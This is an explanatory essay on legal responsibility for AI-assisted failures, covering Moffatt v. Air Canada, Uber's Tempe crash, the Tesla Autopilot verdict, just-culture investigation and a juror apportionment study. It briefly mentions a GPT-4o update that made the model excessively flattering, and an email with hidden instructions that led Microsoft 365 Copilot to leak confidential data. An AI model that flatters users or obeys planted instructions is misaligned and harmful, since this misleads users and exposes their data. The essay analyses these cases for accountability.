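# Attributing Responsibility for AI-Assisted Failures to Individuals or to Organizations

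## How the law separates a person's mistake from an organization's fault

Tort law (the law of compensation for harm), regulation and the study of accidents all address responsibility for AI-assisted failures. When work done with an AI system goes wrong, the fault may lie with the person who used the system, with the organization that built the system or ran the process around it, or with both. That organization may be a developer, which builds and trains the system, or a deployer, which uses it in its own work or services. Courts and regulators try to distinguish one-off errors from organizational fault. A one-off error is a mistake that even a sound process would occasionally let through, so it is little evidence of a flawed process. Organizational fault means the organization is to blame for how it designed, staffed, supervised or corrected its work, and not only for what one employee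 did. Most of the legal tools for making this distinction are older than AI.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows why knowing who pays does not settle who was at fault. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there wrongly said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the discount within a week, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline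 offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

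Rivers's reasoning on carelessness is thin. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision does not record who had tested it or how often it erred. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care mainly because the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That is fair, though a full inquiry into the chatbot would have cost far more than the claim was worth. The result leaves open whether the wrong answer was a one-off error or the product of a process that nobody supervised. The most useful evidence on that point is the employee's email, which shows that from February 2023 the airline had notice, meaning information that should have alerted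 it to a problem. If the chatbot had misled another customer in the same way that summer, that customer would have had a much stronger argument about the airline's process.

### Whose wrong the claimant has to prove

If a telephone agent had given Moffatt the wrong answer, Air Canada would probably have owed the same sum, but on a different legal basis, vicarious liability. This rule makes an employer legally responsible for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of work, even if the employer trained the employee well and was not careless in any other way. Lawyers usually justify it by arguing that a business that profits from its employees' work should also bear the risks of that work, and can insure against them.

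Direct negligence is an organization's own failure to take reasonable care, for example in training, supervision or testing. The claimant does not need to identify a careless employee. Personal liability falls on the employee and, in common-law countries, generally remains even when the employer is also liable. Claimants tend to sue the employer, however, because it has the money to pay them.

| Route | Whose wrong | What the claimant must prove | Is the organization's own care relevant? |
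|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | The employee's | A duty of care, a careless act, and harm that resulted from it | No |
| Vicarious liability | The employee's | The employee's wrong, a relationship of employment (or one close to it), and a link between the wrong and the work | No |
| Direct negligence | The organization's | A duty of care, a careless way of running the work, and harm that resulted from it | Yes, it is the main issue |

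*Moffatt* was in substance a finding of direct negligence, although Rivers did not use that term. He held that the company itself had not taken reasonable care, without naming a careless employee.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI systems, because when a chatbot errs there may be no employee whose wrong the employer could be liable for. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so, unlike a company, it can neither owe a duty of care nor be liable for breaking one. They also separate four meanings of "responsible" that people often confuse: causing an event, having a task or duty as part of a role, being liable to a legal sanction, and being morally to blame. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's answer caused the loss and the airline was legally liable, but nobody established whose role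 it had been to check the answers.

Liability falls on people and companies, which matters for deterrence. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a model has no job or professional standing to lose. The threat of a lawsuit can change what a model does only by changing how an organization deploys it. A judgment against the wrong person in the organization may therefore have no deterrent effect.

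### Many hands, and the nearest pair

In a large organization, so many people contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson (2017) calls this the "problem of many hands" in *Designing Responsibility*. Blaming only individuals means punishing some who could not have prevented the harm, or letting leaders "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Blaming only the organization treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did.

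Thompson still thinks individuals can be responsible. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because every employee could use it, which would leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is also a limited excuse. Executives need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. Thompson would shift attention from outcomes to what he calls design responsibility, under which people who had the knowledge and authority to change a faulty structure but didn't are responsible for the harm it causes. He would also have organizations appoint overseers whose specific job is to watch for structural defects, so that someone can be held to account after the next failure.

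In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability when computers are involved. They are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and software companies' use of licence terms to avoid liability for products they own. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applies the list to machine learning. Air Canada's defence resembled the last two barriers. The airline treated its chatbot as responsible for its own actions, and it cited terms in its tariff, but the second argument failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of those terms.

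Blame for an organization's failure can also fall on one person, usually whoever worked closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave this a name taken from car design. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system he or she had little control over. Her main examples predate the current wave of AI. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they wrongly thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they were inferring it from a different tank. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error, although a clogged pipe that set off the accident had been giving trouble for weeks and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

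The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar course. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, though one mentioned further down that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up on that model and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. In both accidents, somebody above the operators had notice of the problem.

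Elish says she is writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and she does not claim that courts decide cases this way. Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months studying the causes and had assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are most likely to be blamed in the days after a well-publicized accident, before anyone has examined the system, as happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

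### The substitution test

Accident investigators have a tool from the literature on "just culture" for resisting this tendency to blame the nearest person. Just culture is an idea from aviation safety about when to punish staff for errors. *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organization, defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

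To find the boundary, the psychologist James Reason recommends the substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. As Reason (1997) describes it in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the investigator imagines replacing the person who erred with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. The investigator then asks whether the substitute, seeing events as they unfolded at the time, would have behaved any differently. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual only hides faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have made the same error.

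Before applying the substitution test, an investigator establishes whether the person intended the harm, was under the influence of alcohol or drugs, or knowingly broke a safety procedure. Even a deliberate breach may indicate a fault in the organization if the procedure was unavailable, unintelligible or unworkable. Someone who passes the substitution test is probably blameless. If the person fails, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience, and considers negligence only if there are none. Reason's example is the technician whose bad wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in Britain. He fails the test because a properly trained colleague would not have wired the box that way. But he was largely self-taught, had worked without adequate supervision and was trying hard to do the job well, and the official inquiry placed the underlying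 problem in the system. Reason estimates from experience that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless in this sense.

In *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), the English judge Lord Denning held that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure to meet the standard can justify dismissal. The psychologist James Reason objects that every pilot and control-room operator will fall short at some time, so on this view employers should dismiss them all.

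The substitution test, a guide for managers and investigators, considers what a comparable colleague probably would have done, whereas a court deciding a negligence claim considers what a reasonable person should have done. If everyone in an office has slipped into the same bad habit, each employee passes the test, but a court could still find each of them careless. Passing also clears only the individual. It gives a reason to examine the process, but good processes occasionally fail too, so someone still has to show that this one was bad.

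### A clerk with 200 letters a day

In an invented example, an insurance company uses an AI system to draft letters telling customers how long they have to appeal a refused claim. A clerk must approve 200 letters in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each, but comparing the deadline in a letter with the customer's file takes six. The clerk approves a draft that gives a deadline a month too late, and the customer misses the real deadline and loses $2,000.

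Another trained clerk with the same quota would probably have approved the letter too, because checking every date would take 20 hours. The clerk therefore passes the substitution test, and the investigator should turn to whoever set the quota. But if the clerk did everything a reasonable clerk could do, the clerk committed no wrong, and without an employee's wrong the insurer can't be vicariously liable. Clearing the clerk can therefore make the customer's case harder, because the customer must then prove direct negligence in the insurer's quota, software or checks, most of which only the insurer can see.

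In a different version of the case, the quota is 20 letters, the instructions require a check of every date, and colleagues regularly catch such errors, but the clerk skips the check to leave early. This clerk fails the test. The insurer still pays because it is vicariously liable, but the payment is not evidence that its process was poor. If the clerk skipped the check because nobody had ever explained it, the case again resembles Clapham Junction.

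In the original version, someone still has to decide whether the insurer was careless. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, which Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies to AI. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose one letter in 1,000 goes out with a wrong date and each wrong date costs a customer $2,000. For one clerk's 200 letters a day, the expected loss is 200 × 1/1,000 × $2,000, or $400. Software that compares every date with the file might cost $50 a day, so leaving it out would be negligent. Having staff check every date by hand would take 20 hours at, say, $30 an hour, or $600, which is more than the expected loss, so the formula would not require it. The insurer could then be at fault for the missing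 software but not for the quota. If only one letter in 100,000 were wrong, the expected loss would drop to $4 a day, even the software would cost more than it saved, and the bad letter would be a one-off error.

### Why AI makes the line harder to draw

If human typists sent 1,000 letters with the wrong deadline, that would be evidence of many separate mistakes, and so of poor training or supervision. When an AI system writes the letters, all 1,000 errors may come from one line in the insurer's standing instructions to it. The number of failures is then a poor measure of how many careless decisions people made. It still measures the harm, and a high number is a reason to ask why nobody caught the error sooner.

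A single failure can be enough to show that a process is flawed. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. An investigator could have concluded from this one case that the safeguards had a gap, but whether Microsoft had been careless to leave it there is a separate question.

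Human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Htin describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated output despite contrary evidence, and how attention declines when someone passively monitors a system that is usually right. In a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, every participant followed a robot guide that had already malfunctioned instead of taking a clearly marked exit. If nearly any reviewer would have missed an error, the reviewer who did miss it passes the substitution test, and the organization should have to justify relying on that person as its main precaution. Htin proposes making it negligent for a deployer to put a person "in the loop" without designing the work around what people can do, but this is not yet the general law.

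*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for analyzing failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. It draws on an aviation classification with four levels: organizational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. In that classification, the clerk's approval is the unsafe act and the quota is an organizational influence. The paper uses different categories for the agent itself. System factors are choices in training and design that stay the same wherever people use the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are the agent's observable failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly, and they are the closest of the three to the harm.

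Ezell and colleagues write that system factors can be responsible for "entire classes of incidents". Their example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the problem. Incidents in a case like this share a source, but many people contributed to it, possibly without any single decision that a court would call careless.

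The framework is meant to find causes, not assign blame. It depends on records outsiders seldom have: logs of what the agent received and did, a history of changes to the system, and details of its tools. Public incident databases rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a set period, and longer when an investigation needs them. In 2025, Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. A claimant who has to prove direct negligence may find that the evidence no longer exists.

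Some scholars would stop trying to trace fault in such cases. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that human and machine contributions are now often impossible to separate, and that the law should make the enterprise pay under strict or no-fault schemes. Htin objects to such proposals on the grounds that strict liability would burden innovation and that it suits fixed products better than systems that keep changing after release. Strict liability would have simplified Moffatt's claim, because whether the airline took care would not have mattered. It would help less when a regulator decides whether to penalize a company or an American judge sentences one, because both still need to know how the company ran its work.

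## The test driver and the carmaker: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Florida

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the car drive and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which followed a 20-month investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB examined the software, the driver and Uber, her employer. No court ever compared their faults, but the NTSB's findings make such a comparison possible.

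### What the software did

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software. It was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar detected Herzberg some 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had designed the software to erase the record of an object's past positions each time its label changed. As a result, the software kept treating a woman walking across the road as something standing still or travelling along the next lane.

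With 1.2 seconds left, the software placed the "bicycle" squarely in the car's path, too late to steer around it. This triggered a one-second pause called action suppression, which Uber had programmed to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During the pause, the car held off emergency braking while the software rechecked the hazard or the driver took over, but it didn't warn the driver that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if braking within a set limit (7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g) would avoid the collision altogether. Braking within that limit could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert, started a plan to slow down gradually, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

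Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though these are best-case results because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority, which shows that the two companies could remove the technical obstacles.

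### What the driver and her employer did

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Footage from a camera facing her showed that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet computer, but its records showed that she had not touched it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react, and could have prevented the crash. It gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

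The Board also listed contributing causes, several of which it traced to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's test division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events, and smaller crews let Uber put more cars on the road. But the second person had also kept watch and, by being there, reminded the driver to do the job. Managers could have checked on lone drivers by watching the camera recordings, but they seldom did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

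Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The rate of violations is unknown because the company kept no record of checks that found nothing. The violations still gave Uber notice that drivers alone with the software were liable to pick up their phones, and Uber moved to single drivers during the same period. Uber also had notice of jaywalking. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course, but its software had no way to predict such crossings.

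Vasquez knowingly broke a workable rule by streaming a show, so the substitution test does not excuse her. The best argument for organizational fault holds regardless of what she was watching. A conscientious driver whose attention had wandered for the same five seconds would probably have hit Herzberg too, and by March 2018 Uber had removed or weakened nearly everything that could have compensated for such a lapse, including the second crew member and Volvo's automatic braking.

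The Board named two more contributing causes. Herzberg crossed the road outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee automated vehicle tests.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph, put two people in each, and used a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also set up a safety department and dropped action suppression. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

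### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, had worked with Uber before, so the case went to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote on March 4, 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019), a law firm, noted that her office gave no further reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that it had been careless but not criminally so, or that the evidence would not have convinced a jury. She decided eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings.

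No civil court examined Uber's conduct either. Fortune (2019) reported that the company settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. If the family had sued, they would have had to prove Uber's staffing and monitoring failures from other evidence, because a federal statute keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The statute protects the Board's role of investigating to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

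Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had little control over the software and none over the staffing, but did control her use of the phone.

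### Why a jury gave Tesla a third of the fault

A jury in Miami did divide the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. He hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

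McGee admitted that he had been speeding, looking down and reaching for the phone. He settled with Angulo and the Benavides family before *Benavides v. Tesla* came to trial, so he was not a defendant. In August 2025 the jurors nevertheless assigned 67 per cent of the fault to him and 33 per cent to Tesla.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs argued Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, that its checks on driver attention were inadequate, and that the name misled people about what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee was to blame and that no such system could have prevented the crash. The jury evidently accepted much of both accounts, since a carmaker can be at fault for selling a system that makes it easy not to watch the road even when the driver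 is also badly at fault.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief on Tesla's side, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability. The jury therefore assigned Tesla its 33 per cent by deciding whether the car was defective and whether the defect contributed to the harm, without needing to examine whether Tesla had been careless in its engineering. In Florida, however, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The plaintiffs had stressed earlier Autopilot crashes, Tesla's exaggerated claims for the system, and suggestions that the company had deleted data from this crash. Because that evidence concerned the company's conduct over years, the punitive award is the closest thing in the verdict to a judgment on the organization.

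The jurors put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million (Hoodline, 2026). According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), $59 million of that was for Benavides's parents, which leaves $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33 per cent of each sum, and the resulting amounts match those in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

| | Full loss | Tesla's part |
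|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation in total | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Tesla's total bill | – | $242.6 million |

Before the trial Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

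The Washington Legal Foundation argues that a manufacturer should not face punitive damages if it complied with industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if someone else was mainly to blame. It says all three conditions hold here, and it relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Compliance with industry standards is relevant evidence, because gross negligence is hard to prove against a company that did what careful competitors did. McGee's larger share of the fault is a weaker argument against punitive damages. Jurors will often put most of the fault on a driver who was not looking. If that alone ruled out punitive damages, a carmaker could know that its system encouraged inattention, do nothing about it, and still avoid them in most of the resulting crashes.

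Even if Tesla loses on that point, it may pay less. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court, as a fallback, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counts only Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. A one-to-one ratio on the same share, which the Washington Legal Foundation says the Constitution requires here, would reduce the total to about $85 million. If the court counts the full $129 million, the three-times limit would allow $387 million in punitive damages and leave the award unchanged. The jury's division of fault could therefore determine the size of the punitive damages as well as the compensation.

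### Apportionment, and what happens when someone cannot pay

Apportionment divides fault for one harm among several parties, usually in percentages. American states differ on most other points. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain the main rules using the example of a $100,000 loss.

Under comparative negligence, a victim who bears 10 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $90,000, but under the older rule of contributory negligence that victim recovers nothing. Many states compromise by reducing the award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault and cutting it to zero once that share reaches 50 or 51 per cent. It therefore mattered a great deal that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Most of the people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and according to Marquette University Law School, a driver with 67 per cent of the fault would have collected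 nothing from Tesla in most states.

Other rules decide who bears the loss if one defendant has no money. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim goes without the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the compensation owed from any defendant who was at fault, even one with a 1 per cent share. The judgment in *Benavides* held Tesla to its own share, which was $42.6 million in compensation. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed up to $129 million.

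Some states use a threshold here too, making a defendant liable for all the damages only if its share of the fault is large enough. Pennsylvania's threshold is 60 per cent. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. Neither share reached the threshold, but the employer was vicariously liable for the employee, so the court added the two shares. The total of 64 per cent made the employer liable for all the damages. Vicarious liability can therefore increase what an employer owes even when the employer was itself at fault.

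No formula produces the percentages. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes tracing the deliberate choices people made in building, deploying and using an AI system, and grading each party by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. He concedes that how to divide responsibility when many people build one system is still unsolved. In practice, jurors decide the percentages, and their views of machines affect the result.

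### Where jurors put the machine's share

Early experiments with cars produced conflicting results. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both erred, people blamed the automated system less. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that the answer depends on the comparison participants are asked to make. In court, jurors may feel that the machine was at fault, but the law does not let them assign it a share of the blame.

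Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that share. They recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged two of four invented lawsuits over a loss of $100,000:

- A scammer used a cloned voice from a fan forum to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI-written diet plan together with a friend's advice to fast.
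- An AI system reproduced long passages of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded to it.
- An AI system that was supposed to speed up a restaurant's website deleted a neighbouring shop's records.

In each case the defendants were the user who had prompted the system and a company that had developed and deployed it. The researchers call that company the deployer.

The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, which covered lack of care, causation and foreseeability. In the first phase, they divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the remaining three. The third phase tested whether people would adjust their findings once they knew the financial consequences. Two-thirds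 learned a rule with a threshold or an all-or-nothing effect, and the rest learned only proportional rules. Everyone saw a calculator that converted their percentages into dollars.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (about a third) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Participants blamed the AI system more often in the cases about the novel and the deleted records, where the company had contributed to the harm, than in those about the kidnapping and the diet, where it had not. People who saw more human-like qualities in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI system in these cases.

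In the first phase of the case about the novel, three participants happened to divide responsibility identically, assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Their later answers differed.

One participant moved the AI system's whole share to the deployer, which brought the deployer to 55 per cent. Another scaled up the remaining shares, which add up to 85 without the AI system, so the deployer's became 40 ÷ 85, or about 47 per cent, the user's 41 and the victim's 12. A third lowered the deployer's share to 30 per cent and raised the user's to 45 and the victim's to 25. The table shows the most the victim could collect from the deployer if the user had no money. Its last row is an added case in which the deployer's share is 60 per cent.

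| Victim / deployer / user | Deployer pays only its own share | Liable for everything from 51% | Liable for everything from 60% | Joint and several, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| 10 / 60 / 30 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

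At 55 per cent, a deployer in a state with a 60 per cent threshold owes $55,000. The victim is entitled to $90,000 but loses the user's $35,000 share if the user can't pay. If the jury moves five more points from the user to the deployer, the deployer becomes liable for the full $90,000. Adding the AI system's 15 points to the deployer's 40 falls just short of the threshold, but another juror might have assigned the system 20. If the user were the deployer's employee, a court that followed *Spencer* would add the user's 35 points to the deployer's 40, and the total of 75 would pass the threshold without the AI system's share.

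In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI system, or 73 per cent, participants moved some of its fault to the victim, the user or both when they divided the fault again without it. That figure counts departures from a standard under which the deployer should absorb all of that fault, a policy view the participants had no reason to hold. If the standard is instead proportional scaling, which is how American law usually redistributes the share of a party that cannot pay, the figure falls to 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence of a tilt against users and victims. It is still uncertain, because some participants may have changed their minds, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list.

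Knowing the rule made little difference. Only 10 of 258 answers from people who had learned a threshold or all-or-nothing rule crossed the line in the third phase, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect on its own, though pooling them gave a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. The estimates for the individual rules are too imprecise to exclude a larger effect. Those who crossed the line and gave a reason did not mention the money. One participant raised a deployer's share from 10 per cent to exactly 51, assuming that the company had promised the user that the data would be safe, although the case included no such promise. Another cut a victim's share from 50 per cent to 49 and kept the same explanation as before.

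Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would protect victims when fault shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. A small company could also have to pay for the whole loss when it had only a small share of the fault, a drawback that the researchers acknowledge but consider justified. Lawmakers are already choosing different rules from one another. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover AI products released from December 9, 2026, allow joint and several liability. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

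The study is better evidence of people's first instincts than of verdicts, because each participant read a paragraph alone, while jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to agree with one another.

### Does blaming the operator keep operators alert?

There is a serious argument for holding drivers like Vasquez and McGee responsible even if the company was also at fault. Each had a simple task and enough time to do it, and only the driver could have put the phone away. Holding only Uber and Tesla responsible would give drivers less reason to watch the road. The NTSB's finding that an attentive driver could have avoided Herzberg supports this argument, because it means Uber had not given Vasquez an impossible job.

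The reply draws on research the Board reviewed about how people lose attention when they passively monitor a machine, which psychologists call automation complacency. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are more likely to miss failures in a system that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A driver on that route could work many shifts without needing to prevent a crash, and the Board concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring under such conditions. The Board had already named inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, both involving cars with driver assistance.

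This research explains a driver's wandering attention better than it explains a decision to watch a television show. The Board called Vasquez's longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds on an earlier lap, a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it also described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be right if boredom makes the phone tempting. It is reasonable to use the threat of punishment to deter drivers from starting a video, but the threat can do much less about attention that fades without any decision.

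Uber already had such a threat and had dismissed nine drivers for using their phones. But a driver who expects nobody to check the recordings has little reason to fear the rule, and Uber decided how often they were checked.

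## Invented citations in court filings: when the law firm answers for its lawyers

Law firms, like Uber, often have a written rule against the conduct that later gets them into trouble. Since 2023, lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing court decisions that an AI system had invented and nobody had looked up. Judges call these hallucinations. Arguments in American and English courts rest largely on earlier decisions, so an invented one can mislead the judge. Even when it doesn't, the other side has to spend money exposing it.

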